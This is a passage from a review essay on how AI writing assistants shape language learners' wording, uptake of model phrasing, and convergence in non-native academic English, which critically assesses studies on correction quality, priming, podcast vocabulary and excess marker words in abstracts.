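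GPT-5's total is lower because it produced no answer for one sentence. The grammar scores show that models find and fix common errors, but the scores exclude needless changes, which Karpo and Chernodub found to be frequent. The scores for technical terms vary much more. GPT-4o made minor stylistic changes to the tomato sentence and left all the everyday descriptions in place. A student who received that answer would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing, and could hardly tell it apart from one from a model that had checked and approved the terms.

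The prompt mattered even more than the choice of model. In another comparison, GPT-4o supplied 4 of 18 terms with a general prompt and 17 with one that named the course and topic and asked for attention to terminology and register. Šekrst and Kovačić conclude that a teacher's knowledge makes the difference, since a teacher wrote the better prompt.

That seems only partly right. A biotechnology student knows she is writing about food science and could tell the model so, but she may not know that her wording is too informal for the field. The better prompt directed the model to this problem. It is encouraging that such a simple instruction worked, but the test used only five sentences from one field, so the size of the effect is uncertain. None of the six models is among the newest, and the larger Claude and Gemini models did better than the smaller ones, so the gaps may already have narrowed.

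Models also differ in whether they tell a learner that usage is divided. One test sentence began "Neither the results nor the methodology suggests". Some authorities want "suggests", to agree with the nearer noun, while others allow "suggest". GPT-4o gave one form or the other depending on its settings and did not mention the disagreement. GPT-5 explained the rule about the nearer noun and noted that reversing the nouns would permit a plural verb. Claude Opus 4.6 considered both forms before choosing one and explained the competing rules. A learner who saw only GPT-4o's answer would mistake a disputed usage for a settled rule.

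Learners may get no explanation at all for a model's corrections. When Šekrst and Kovačić gave sentences to ChatGPT without their special prompt, it returned corrected versions without identifying the errors. Learners can ask for reasons, but only if they suspect there is something to ask about.

The quality of such explanations is surprisingly hard to judge. *CLIX* (2025) had people rate a model's Spanish explanations of English idioms, which were meant to help language learners. The raters' agreement was 0.64 on fluency but only 0.42 on accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The paper lists as a typical error an explanation of "dice with death" as taking part in a risky activity that could result in death, on the grounds that this takes the mention of death too literally. But the idiom does mean risking one's life, and many teachers would accept the explanation.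 Learners can't be expected to sort good explanations from bad ones if evaluators cannot agree on such cases.

Early models made plainer mistakes. For her thesis, *Unmasking ChatGPT*, Farr (2024) talked with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that they made false statements about grammar and word meanings, especially in specialized fields. She advised people to use ChatGPT for language learning only if they could check its answers or were supervised by someone who could. Most of her examples concern models that are now out of date, and her advice looks too strict for ordinary grammar. It is still reasonable for specialized vocabulary, although people who can check the answers have the least need to ask.

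### Weaker and stronger learners

Learners who know less English have more to gain from a model's suggestions but are less able to judge them. In Kim, Kim and colleagues' interviews, the less proficient writers had more trouble choosing. A more proficient one, who wrote about eight emails a day and read many from native speakers, said he knew which expressions were common and had "no trouble picking the right suggestion". Nobody tested whether his choices were right. Sakai and colleagues also concluded that how well their four learners used ChatGPT's corrections reflected their proficiency.

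In *The Crutch or the Ceiling?*, Susanto, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied a larger group, 90 secondary-school students of English in Hong Kong. The first 44 wrote stories in 2022 with early models such as GPT-2, which usually produced one to several sentences at a time. The other 46 wrote feature articles with chatbots after ChatGPT's release. All the students highlighted the passages a model had written or substantially revised. One of the researchers and an experienced teacher then graded each text for content, language and organization, using the scheme for Hong Kong's school-leaving examination.

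The newer models raised weaker students' grades and the range of their vocabulary, and Susanto and colleagues warn that this can hide how well a student really writes. Stronger students used the models more for choosing words and reducing errors. Across the texts, more help from a model was associated with lower grades.

The study does not show that relying on a model makes writing worse, because students who expected to do badly may have asked for more help. The comparison between old and new models is also uncertain, because the two groups wrote in different genres and a feature article may suit a chatbot better than a story does. The paper's list of available chatbots includes some, such as Claude 3, that came out after the study's stated end date of June 2023, so it is unclear which models the students used.

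The results still fit the other evidence on proficiency. A weaker learner can produce a text well above her own level by accepting a model's sentences, but she then has to judge writing harder than anything she could write. A stronger learner who asks about one word in her own sentence has a much easier decision. Stronger learners' advantage may come partly from asking smaller questions, which weaker learners could do too.

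### Making writers give a reason

The best evidence that people can learn to judge suggestions more carefully comes from the experiment Tao and colleagues ran in a data science course at an American university. The students were not recruited as second-language learners, and most of the suggestions concerned content and argument. But the experiment is relevant here because it measured how often people accepted both good and bad suggestions.

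Each student wrote a short proposal for analyzing educational data and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. The researchers had designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. The flaws were an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to only accept or reject each suggestion and 64 to also write a brief reason for each decision. The calibration figures in the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

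| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Calibration | 16 points | 45 points |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |

Requiring students to give a reason nearly tripled their calibration score. They accepted sound suggestions at least as often as before, so they had not just become more suspicious. The difference in how many accepted all eight suggestions is less certain and could be due to chance. Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to help by itself. In a third group, who could accept everything with a single choice, 32% did so, compared with the 31% who accepted all eight one by one.

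The students often gave weak reasons. Many who accepted flawed suggestions wrote something like "worth adding". Others rejected a bad suggestion for a poor reason. Of the 24 who turned down the dubious theory because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, 18 gave no other reason and did not notice that the theory was fabricated or misrepresented. Only 14 students mentioned a factual problem. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending more time. Excluding students who accepted everything, those who gave reasons typically spent about five minutes on the eight suggestions, and the others about two. In addition, half of the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than a current model would normally produce.

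Tao and colleagues worry that their method mainly helps people who are already well prepared, since some of the students who recognized the false theory already knew something about theories of learning. A language learner who cannot tell that "furnish your comments" is stiff may accept it and write "sounds more professional" as her reason. Asking her for evidence, such as a dictionary label or a sentence from a real email, might work better because she could find this without a native speaker's intuition, though Tao and colleagues did not test this.

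Fujieda recommends a similar exercise for second-language writers. Students first write a draft with little or no help, then use AI and briefly explain why they accepted, changed or rejected each major suggestion. They can also compare their original draft, the AI revision and their final version. This first draft gives students a record of what they meant to say, which should help them more with noticing changes of meaning than with noticing problems of tone. Fujieda's article does not report a trial of the exercise.

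### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried to make a model's influence visible while people write. They first had 47 people who reported being fluent in English write about a short story, with an AI suggestion on screen for one of two tasks. On average, words shared by a response and the suggestion made up 10.8% of all the different words in the two texts when writers had seen the suggestion, and 9.3% when they had not. The difference is small, and some overlap is inevitable when everyone writes about the same story. But the responses also moved closer to the suggestion in structure and sentiment, and more writers mentioned using its general direction than its wording.

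Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that displays this kind of similarity in a side panel and updates it as the writer types. Four university students, not recruited as language learners, tried it. One watched a bar jump after pasting in AI text, and another tried to lower the bars. But a third saw that the similarity was low and concluded that they "could rely more on it".

The display could help a learner who wants to keep her own voice and has not noticed how much of the text is no longer hers. It cannot help her judge whether a phrase is good, because it measures only how close her text is to the suggestion. If a model correctly changes "strong rain" to "heavy rain", she could lower the similarity shown by changing it back.

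## Whether learners keep using what they take from models

A learner who accepts a model's "heavy rain" in place of "strong rain" improves her sentence, but not necessarily her English. The model has changed how she uses the language only if she keeps writing "heavy rain" instead of going back to "strong rain". She could also keep using wording she would be better off without, such as "furnish your comments".

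### Copying, uptake and acquisition

Copying means moving a model's words into a text, and researchers can detect it by comparing the model's output with the learner's draft. Uptake occurs when a learner reuses a form herself soon after a partner or tool has supplied it, for example by typing "heavy rain" later in the same chat. To demonstrate uptake, researchers must show that the partner or tool used the form first and that the learner was not already using it.

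Acquisition means lasting command of a form. To show it, researchers need to test learners with a later task on a new topic, done without help. They also need a comparison group, because students on a language course usually improve anyway.

A better draft doesn't always mean that the learner has learned more. In a seven-week experiment at a Chinese university, Yan had 117 second-year students revise their writing with feedback from ChatGPT. Some worked through the feedback alone, and others with a teacher, with classmates or with both. Those who worked alone improved their drafts the most, but those who worked with a teacher made the most progress on a similar new task afterward. Many studies grade only the revised drafts, which in this experiment would have made working alone look like the best method. Zhou and Du Preez note that research on AI-assisted L2 writing has focused mostly on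 correcting grammar and much less on acquiring it.

### How reuse might become a habit

People tend to reuse a sentence pattern they have just met, which psychologists call structural priming. *Structural priming facilitates L2 learning of the dative alternation in Mandarin* (Zhu and Grüter, 2024) gives the example of someone who hears "Mary gave a cake to David" and becomes more likely to say "John sent books to Lily" than "John sent Lily books". The first two sentences have the same structure, though they share almost no words.

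This could lead to learning because, according to one theory, people constantly predict how a sentence will continue and adjust their expectations slightly when they are wrong. Each adjustment makes the pattern they encountered easier to produce next time, and over many sentences these adjustments could add up to a habit. The theory implies that surprising patterns should have a larger effect than familiar ones, and studies of native speakers have found this.

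The evidence is mixed on whether second-language learners keep using the patterns they meet. Zhu and Grüter describe a study in which German learners of English reused a pattern more than native speakers did immediately after meeting it, but not in a test straight after the session. In another, French speakers were still producing more English passives a week later. Korean learners of English showed a stronger lasting effect when they had to guess what a partner would write before seeing the sentence than when they just retyped it.

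Zhu and Grüter had 41 classroom learners of Mandarin guess how a virtual partner would describe a picture and then read the partner's sentence, which always combined verb and structure correctly. Afterward the learners produced more of these combinations and rated them as more acceptable, but they did not rate incorrect combinations any lower. If the same holds for English, a learner who keeps reading "discuss the plan" in a chatbot's answers may start to write it without concluding that "discuss about the plan" is wrong, and may go on using both. The final test came on the same day as the practice, so the experiment does not show whether the changes lasted.

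### A classmate and an AI as speaking partners

The most detailed evidence on uptake from a model comes from *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026), a study of 78 learners of German in their second or third year at four universities in Belgium and the United States. Each learner played a spot-the-difference game in German twice, once with a classmate and once with a voice system built on an OpenAI model, using pictures of rooms in a haunted house. Before each game, the learner described one version of the rooms alone.

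The AI dominated the conversation, even though the researchers had told it to keep its turns to one or two sentences. Learners took an average of 22 turns with it and 67 with a classmate. Their turns with the AI were longer, at 18 words compared with 12, but they probably said about half as much in total as they did with a classmate.

To measure grammatical uptake, the researchers looked at phrases whose form depends on German gender and case, such as "mit dem Hund" ("with the dog"). The first time a learner used such a phrase in a conversation, the researchers counted a match if the partner had recently said it. The table shows the average number of matches per learner.

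| Where the partner's phrase had to occur | With the AI | With a classmate |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's last three turns | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Last 15 seconds of the partner's speech | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Partner's last 15 phrases of this kind | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Anywhere earlier in the conversation | 7.3 | 5.4 |

The third row is the fairest comparison because it uses 15 phrases from each partner. The AI's turns were longer, so its last three turns gave the learner more German to reuse. With the number of phrases equal, the AI's advantage was smaller but still reliable. In the last row, which covers the whole conversation, the difference could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for how much each partner said.

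Phrases that learners reused from further back (the fourth row minus the third) averaged 2.1 with the AI and 2.2 with a classmate. The AI therefore seems to have increased only immediate reuse. This is a little discouraging for anyone hoping that the phrases would last, although reuse after a few minutes is weak evidence about reuse after a month.

Whether learners spoke with an AI or a classmate did not reliably predict how many words they adopted from their partner, after the researchers accounted for the number of new words and how much the learner spoke. The AI introduced about 80 words that the learner had not used when first describing a picture, and a classmate introduced about 36. Learners picked up 9% of the AI's new words and 16% of the classmate's.

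Scheinberg and colleagues think the AI's complete, regular sentences were easier to reuse than a classmate's fragments and false starts. That is plausible, but the classmate was also a learner. A fluent German speaker might have had the same effect as the AI, in which case the advantage would come from fluency and have little to do with language models.

Their measure is also narrower than structural priming in the usual sense, because it counts a match only if the noun is the same. A learner who repeats "mit dem Hund" may have remembered it as a fixed phrase. To show that she had learned the pattern, she would have to produce something like "mit dem Geist" ("with the ghost") without having just heard it.

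These results don't show that learners acquired the forms. The session lasted only about 90 minutes, and the partners were describing nearly identical scenes, so they needed many of the same phrases anyway. For vocabulary, the researchers excluded words that the learner had already used in her first description, but they had no such baseline for grammar, so some learners may already have known phrases like "mit dem Hund". Learners' accuracy on these forms was also about the same with the AI (82%, compared with 80%). Scheinberg and colleagues say that they measured short-term reuse and that only delayed tests could show learning.

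A chatbot may also pick up the learner's wording. If both of them say "haunted staircase" by the end of a chat, the overlap does not show who used the phrase first. Scheinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only what the partner had said first. Beccia, Park and Williams, in *Co-Adaptation in Learner–ChatGPT Dyadic Interaction*, point out that most research has examined outcomes such as learners' scores or final drafts, and has paid little attention to how learner and chatbot affect each other turn by turn.

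### Word choices after the conversation ends

An experiment shows that native speakers can keep using a chatbot's word choices after the chat ends, at least briefly. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with an AI partner. For each of several pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers randomly chose which word the AI would use. Participants then described the pictures aloud.

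During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word 17%. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot. They still used its word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the chatbot caused the difference. Yakura and colleagues call the effect durable, which is too strong a word for three minutes, though they also call it an early signal. The participants already knew both "mug" and "cup", so the chatbot only changed which one came to mind. A learner who knows only "cup" has to learn "mug" first, and this experiment cannot show whether a short chat would be enough for that. A learner who half knows both words might be easier to influence than a native speaker, because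 fewer years of other English have shaped her preference.

### Tests weeks later, without help

A few studies have tested learners again after they stopped using a model. One of the larger studies, *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy* (Aldamen, Alawneh and colleagues, 2026), included 120 students of English at a Jordanian university. (EFL stands for English as a foreign language.) Two classes did not use ChatGPT, two used it in the ordinary way, and two used a version that prompted them for reasons and counterexamples but left all the final wording to the student. All the students wrote argumentative essays without AI before the course unit, after it and four weeks later. The table gives the average scores out of 20.

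| Essay without AI | No ChatGPT | Ordinary ChatGPT | ChatGPT that asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.60 | 9.80 | 10.38 |
| Straight after | 11.30 | 12.08 | 13.83 |
| Four weeks later | 11.48 | 11.55 | 13.55 |

Students who used ordinary ChatGPT gained 1.75 points by the final essay, compared with 0.88 for those who did not use it, and the difference was reliable after adjusting for starting scores and other factors. But the ChatGPT group started lower and both groups finished with almost the same score, so the ChatGPT group may partly have been catching up. Students whose chatbot asked questions did clearly better than either group.

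Aldamen and colleagues also traced material from ChatGPT's answers into the students' drafts. With ordinary ChatGPT, 52.5% of what they traced was direct copying, compared with 2.5% when the chatbot asked questions. The group that copied least also kept the largest gains. But each method was used in only two classes, so differences between teachers or classes could explain part of this. The questions also trained students in the kind of argument the essays required.

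The essay scores measure the quality of the argument, so they don't show whether the students kept any of ChatGPT's wording. The researchers seem to have the data to find out, since they have 256 records of copying by the ordinary ChatGPT group and the essays the same students wrote four weeks later. Someone could search those essays for the copied phrases and check whether the students had used them before the course.

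*Google Gemini-assisted writing and lexical appropriateness in EFL Paragraph Writing* (Prasodjo, Kweldju and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, examined vocabulary. Fourteen Indonesian students, from elementary to lower-intermediate level, wrote a paragraph alone, revised one with Gemini and later wrote another without it. The variety of their vocabulary did not change significantly across the three tasks.

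This result is hard to interpret. If variety did not increase even while students were using Gemini, they had no measurable gain to keep. Fourteen students are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. And variety is a poor measure of what someone has picked up from a model, because a student's vocabulary could come to resemble Gemini's without becoming more varied. One of the two measures, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, stays the same if a student replaces "big problem" with "pressing issue".

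*Improving Academic Writing Proficiency for EFL Students* (Bacon and Kraus, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from 92 international students at a Thai university. One group followed the usual textbook, another compared their own writing with printed sample essays for IELTS, an English test that many universities require, and a third used worksheets to compare their own essays with paraphrases by GPT-3.5. On the writing test afterward, the GPT-3.5 group averaged 94.3%, compared with 74.0% for the textbook group and 73.7% for the sample-essay group.

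A paraphrase of the student's own essay shows her how someone else might express what she meant, which a sample essay on another subject cannot do. The exercise also resembles the guessing task that helped the Korean learners, because the student writes her own sentence before she sees the alternative. Still, a difference of 20 percentage points is surprisingly large for a change of exercise, and the result needs to be replicated. A test at the end of a course also doesn't measure what students remember months later.

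Two other studies included delayed measures. In one, *Direct vs. Reformulation Feedback through ChatGPT on EFL Learners’ Writings*, students whose writing ChatGPT had reworded still showed better vocabulary in a delayed revision, but neither rewording nor direct correction significantly improved grammatical accuracy. A revision is weaker evidence than a new text, since students may remember what ChatGPT suggested.

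In *Integrating ChatGPT for vocabulary learning and retention*, 71 Saudi learners either practiced vocabulary with ChatGPT or had traditional lessons, and the ChatGPT group did significantly better. These students were studying words and doing exercises on them. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix an email is trying to send the email, and may remember much less of the chatbot's wording.

### Model prose on the web

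Learners can also pick up a model's habits without using one, because they read text that other people produced with AI. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026. The software detected significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of all the pages and on over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release.

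The amount of AI text depends on the kind of site. In samples from 2026, the software flagged about 9% of pages on .com addresses, under 5% on .org, and around 1% on the .edu and .gov addresses that American universities and government bodies use. Some of these are false alarms, since the same software flagged about 1% of .com pages and 0.6% of .edu pages in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The increase on .com sites is far too large for false alarms to explain, but the figure for .edu sites is barely above the old error rate. A learner who practices reading on university websites would see much less AI text than one who reads shopping guides.

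Bestvater and colleagues also counted 27 words that models favor, including "delve" and "tapestry" but also ordinary words like "key" and "significant". On pages published since ChatGPT's release, the frequency of these words rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. Constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but occurred only about once in 4,000 words. A learner who reads widely will therefore see the favored words fairly often and the construction much less often. How much of this text learners read is unknown, because a random sample counts a page nobody visits the same as a popular one.

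### "Delve" in podcasts

Changes in written English may just reflect people pasting in model output. Unscripted speech is better evidence that people have absorbed the words that models overuse, and two research groups have looked for these words in podcasts.

In their enlarged study, which includes recordings up to April 2026, Yakura and colleagues analyzed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged spontaneous. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using a weighted combination of other words that had followed the same trend as "delve" before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. It was 9% above the estimate in a general sample of podcasts and 7% below it in sports podcasts.

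Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, and in the latest months it had fallen to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts. By then people were widely discussing the word as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their estimates. Of the 36 words that GPT models favored most, 28 became more common after the release, 13 of them by more than chance would likely explain.

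The other study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), compared word frequencies in 1,326 episodes of conversational science and technology podcasts between two periods, mostly 2019–2021 and 2023–2025, using about 11 million words from each. Twenty words that models overuse became about 23% more frequent on average, while their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be chance. But "delve" did not increase significantly, and "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common.

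The studies' estimates for "delve" are almost the same, although their findings seem to disagree. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues collected, use of the word rose by 47%, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. That is only about 32 uses in the first period and 47 in the second, too few to rule out chance. The larger study, by Yakura and colleagues, could detect the change. The later period in Anderson and colleagues' data also includes both the rise and part of the fall that Yakura and colleagues found.

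The two studies differ more on the cause. Anderson and colleagues leave it open, because many of these words were already spreading before ChatGPT, and a word like "align" may have become more common because people now talk about aligning AI with human values. Yakura and colleagues tested 28 earlier dates as imaginary release dates for ChatGPT and found no comparable acceleration after any of them, which makes it less likely that the words were simply continuing an old trend. However, neither team knew which speakers used chatbots, so neither can connect a person's exposure to their speech.

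Podcast hosts and guests speak English confidently enough to do it in public, so they are not a sample of learners, and neither study analyzed non-native speakers separately. Most of these speakers presumably knew "delve" long before ChatGPT and could stop using it when it became embarrassing. A learner who first met the word in a chatbot's answer might not know that it had become embarrassing, or might have no other verb ready.

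### What a decisive study would measure

Anderson and colleagues say that to settle the cause, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, record how much AI text they see and how they use AI, and track their choice of words. Yakura's synonym experiment suggests adding a randomized test for learners. Researchers could check how often each learner already uses two suitable expressions, such as "furthermore" and "in addition", then randomly choose which one a chatbot supplies to that learner. Weeks and months later, all the learners would write and speak about new topics without help.

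lasting influence = share using an expression among learners whose chatbot supplied it − share using it among learners whose chatbot supplied the alternative

If, to use invented figures, 30% of the first group and 12% of the second wrote "furthermore" three months later, the chatbot's lasting influence would be 18 percentage points. Both groups would have had the same lessons and the same amount of chatbot help, so neither the lessons nor the amount of help could explain the difference. A third group that met the same expressions in texts written by people would show whether a chatbot has more influence than ordinary reading.

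The later tasks should include a message to a friend as well as an essay, because a learner who writes "furthermore" in both has remembered the word but not that it is formal. The researchers would also have to record what learners read and what they ask chatbots outside the study, or at least have learners keep a diary, because three months of other conversations could easily hide the effect of the expressions the experiment supplied.

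## Whether non-native writing is becoming more uniform, and why

Researchers do not yet know how long learners keep a model's wording. But non-native writing could become more uniform even if learners keep none of it, because a model can standardize every text that someone pastes in. If an Italian and a Korean researcher both have a chatbot polish their abstracts, the abstracts may sound alike, although neither researcher's English has changed.

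Convergence means the differences between groups of writers shrink over time. It is easy to confuse with a change that all groups make. Suppose "crucial" occurs in 2% of Korean authors' abstracts and 4% of American authors' abstracts. If both figures double, the difference between the groups grows from two percentage points to four.

Most of the evidence comes from research papers, because databases hold millions of them with dates and authors' addresses. As a result, we know more about professionals than about learners.

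### Measuring excess vocabulary

To see how much models have changed the wording of papers, researchers have to estimate what the wording would have been without them. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method from studies that count excess deaths in a pandemic. They took 15 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and recorded what share of each year's abstracts contained a given word. They drew a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022 to get the share to expect in 2024, and compared that with the real one in two ways:

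gap = observed share − expected share

ratio = observed share / expected share

The ratio of a word's actual frequency to its expected frequency is better for picking out rare words, while the gap between the two is better for picking out common ones. In 2024 "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was modest, but it appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts.

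Vocabulary changes every year, so the researchers ran the same analysis on earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap of more than one percentage point. During the COVID pandemic, there were up to 190 excess words in a year, almost all related to subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454 excess words, almost all related to style, and mostly verbs. It is hard to think of a cause other than language models.

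*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports, for example, that 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these" in December 2025, compared with the 33% predicted from the 2018 to 2022 trend.

If nothing else made "these" more common, a model must have helped with at least 17% of the abstracts. The real minimum is higher, because some of the abstracts that a model edited would have contained "these" anyway. Suppose that every edited abstract contains the word, and that the others contain it at the expected rate:

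observed share = share edited + (1 − share edited) × expected share

share edited = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 0.25

Models must have edited at least 25% of abstracts to bring the share containing "these" to 50%, and more than that if they add the word to only some of the abstracts they edit. Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the calculation on whole papers, using sets of marker words. They estimate that 89% of papers from December 2025 had some help from a model.

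Like the word counts by Kousha and Thelwall, the method cannot show whether an author pasted the word "crucial" from a chatbot or typed it herself after seeing it in many recent papers. Kobak and colleagues suspect that such borrowing is much rarer and slower than direct editing, but they could not test this. Other authors avoid words known as signs of AI, which lowers the count. The method also becomes less reliable each year, because it uses a trend line from 2018 to 2022 to estimate what people would write unaided after several years of reading model prose.

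### Language background and the use of models

Non-native writers seem to use models more than native speakers, though how much more is unclear. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates the fraction of AI-generated sentences in over two million biomedical papers. Between 2021 and 2024, this fraction grew by about 400% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and by 183% in papers from English-speaking ones.

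These percentages make the difference look larger than it is. The fraction rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in the first group, an increase of 16 percentage points, and from 0.06 to 0.17 in the second, an increase of 11. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so the starting values must be mostly false alarms, and the first group's growth looks so fast partly because it had fewer of them. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Liu and colleagues estimated that the increase was on average only 2 points larger in non-English-speaking countries.

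The AI-generated fraction of a country's papers tended to rise more where average English proficiency was lower (the correlation was −0.65). Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, it rose from 0.05 to 0.08 in Dutch papers and from 0.04 to 0.14 in Chinese ones.

Holzwarth and colleagues found much wider differences in papers from 2025. The table shows the share of papers containing at least one of 251 marker words and the resulting estimates of how many papers had help from a model.

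| First author's country | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | Papers with a marker word, 2025 | Estimated use of models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly English-speaking countries | 92% | 96% | 37% |
| All other countries | 79% | 95% | 72% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% |
| France | 88% | 93% | 33% |
| Japan | 68% | 86% | 55% |
| China | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% |

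The difference between the first two rows shrank from 13 percentage points to 1, which Holzwarth and colleagues describe as strong convergence. The measure probably exaggerates the convergence because it counts a paper once whether it contains one marker word or thirty. The English-speaking countries started at 92%, so their figure could not rise much even if their papers now use these words far more often.

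In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), Siler covers more fields, scoring 7.3 million articles from four publishers on their use of 228 words. He estimated that models had influenced 57% of the articles from 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Closeness to English as a primary language and economic development were among the key predictors of differences between regions.

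Holzwarth and colleagues think Siler's estimate of 57% is too low, because his method assumes that people and models use the marker words at rates that never overlap. Topaz and Bahl, in a reply to Siler, doubt that word counts can support such an estimate at all. Lee (2026) reports their objection in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*: a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many authors use models, and researchers should not use it to explain which authors do. Lee's own results vary widely by method. For the same collection of Korean abstracts from 2026, one calculation gives a minimum of 33% and Holzwarth and colleagues' method gives 72%.

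The objection is strongest for comparisons between native and non-native writers. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and removing words that sound unnatural. If a British author cuts "pivotal" from ChatGPT's revision and a Korean author keeps it, only the Korean author's use is counted. Some of the difference between countries may therefore reflect how well authors can judge a model's wording rather than how often they use a model.

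The objection weakens the evidence for convergence less. If papers from Seoul and London now use more similar words, they have become more alike, whether their authors or a language model chose those words.

### Whether papers are moving toward American English

Marker words are only a small part of style. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader measure. It covers 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. The researchers used a program that represents texts as lists of numbers to calculate how similar each article's title and abstract were, on average, to those of American articles from the same field and year.

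An article counted as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained a word from a list of markers that had at least quadrupled in frequency in its field. Compared with other articles in the same journal and year, these articles moved closer to American ones, by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. The effect was strongest in lower-impact journals and among teams from a single country, especially if that country's language was distant from English. These authors probably have the least access to editors or English-speaking colleagues.

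The 0.4% change is very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, since the average similarity was 0.82 and the standard deviation was 0.03. The change remained when the researchers compared the articles with American ones from 2021, which chatbots could not have influenced. When they required two marker words instead of one, the change was smaller and did not appear until 2024.

The result is also hard to interpret because the label covers different kinds of author in different years. Someone who wrote "delve" in 2021 chose it without ChatGPT, whereas many of those whose articles contained it in 2024 had used a model. Every benchmark was also American. If models make abstracts more like the typical scientific abstract from any country, they will become more similar to American articles, but also to Dutch or Indian ones. To show that abstracts are moving toward American English in particular,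 Filimonovic and colleagues would have needed a comparison with another variety.

*Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) measures the range of vocabulary in 1.25 million abstracts from a preprint server, where researchers post papers before journals review them. After ChatGPT's release, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose for all authors, but it rose most for teams of non-native speakers, who had caught up with native speakers by November 2024.

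The researchers used GPT-4o to classify authors as native or non-native speakers by their names. When they checked where 100 of the authors had taken a first degree, 11 seemed to be in the wrong group. But a name is better evidence of ancestry than of first language, and a Californian called Chen could easily be classified as a non-native speaker. An equal range of vocabulary also doesn't mean that two groups write alike, since they could have few words in common.

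In *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 823,798 abstracts from 2014 to 2023, using authors' countries to classify them as native or non-native English speakers. In 2023 the two groups' writing became more alike in vocabulary, sentence structure and linking words. Abstracts from China, India and Japan changed more than those from France, Britain or the United States.

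Marker words contributed little to this early narrowing. In samples of computer science abstracts, the adjectives that ChatGPT favors became about 14% more frequent among authors in English-speaking countries and 13% more frequent among authors elsewhere. (These figures are calculated from the published word counts, which do not match the 12% that Bao and colleagues report for the first group.) The study ends a year after ChatGPT's release, so the two groups' use of these adjectives may have diverged since.

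### Guessing an author's first language

If non-native writing is losing its distinctive features, it should be getting harder to guess an author's first language. Utami and Sasano tested this in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* and found that it had become harder, but that most of the change came before chatbots.

Researchers trained two open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, to sort abstracts into eight groups: American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They trained the models on 200 abstracts from each group and tested them on 1,200 abstracts from computational linguistics, with 50 from each group in each of three periods. The second period starts in 2016, when Google introduced neural machine translation, and the third in 2023.

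Nobody had recorded the authors' first languages, so Utami and Sasano inferred them from the authors' countries. They assigned an author to a country only if both the author's name and institution matched it, and they used a paper only if its first, second and last authors came from the same country.

The table shows the results for the Qwen3 classifier. Utami and Sasano report F1 scores for the rewriting experiment, which give equal weight to precision and recall, so the table includes F1 as well as accuracy.

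| Abstracts from | Accuracy | F1, original abstracts | F1, after GPT-4o rewrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2016–2022 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The Gemma 3 classifier's accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.63 and then to 0.59, compared with 0.125 for random guessing. For both classifiers, only the first drop was statistically significant.

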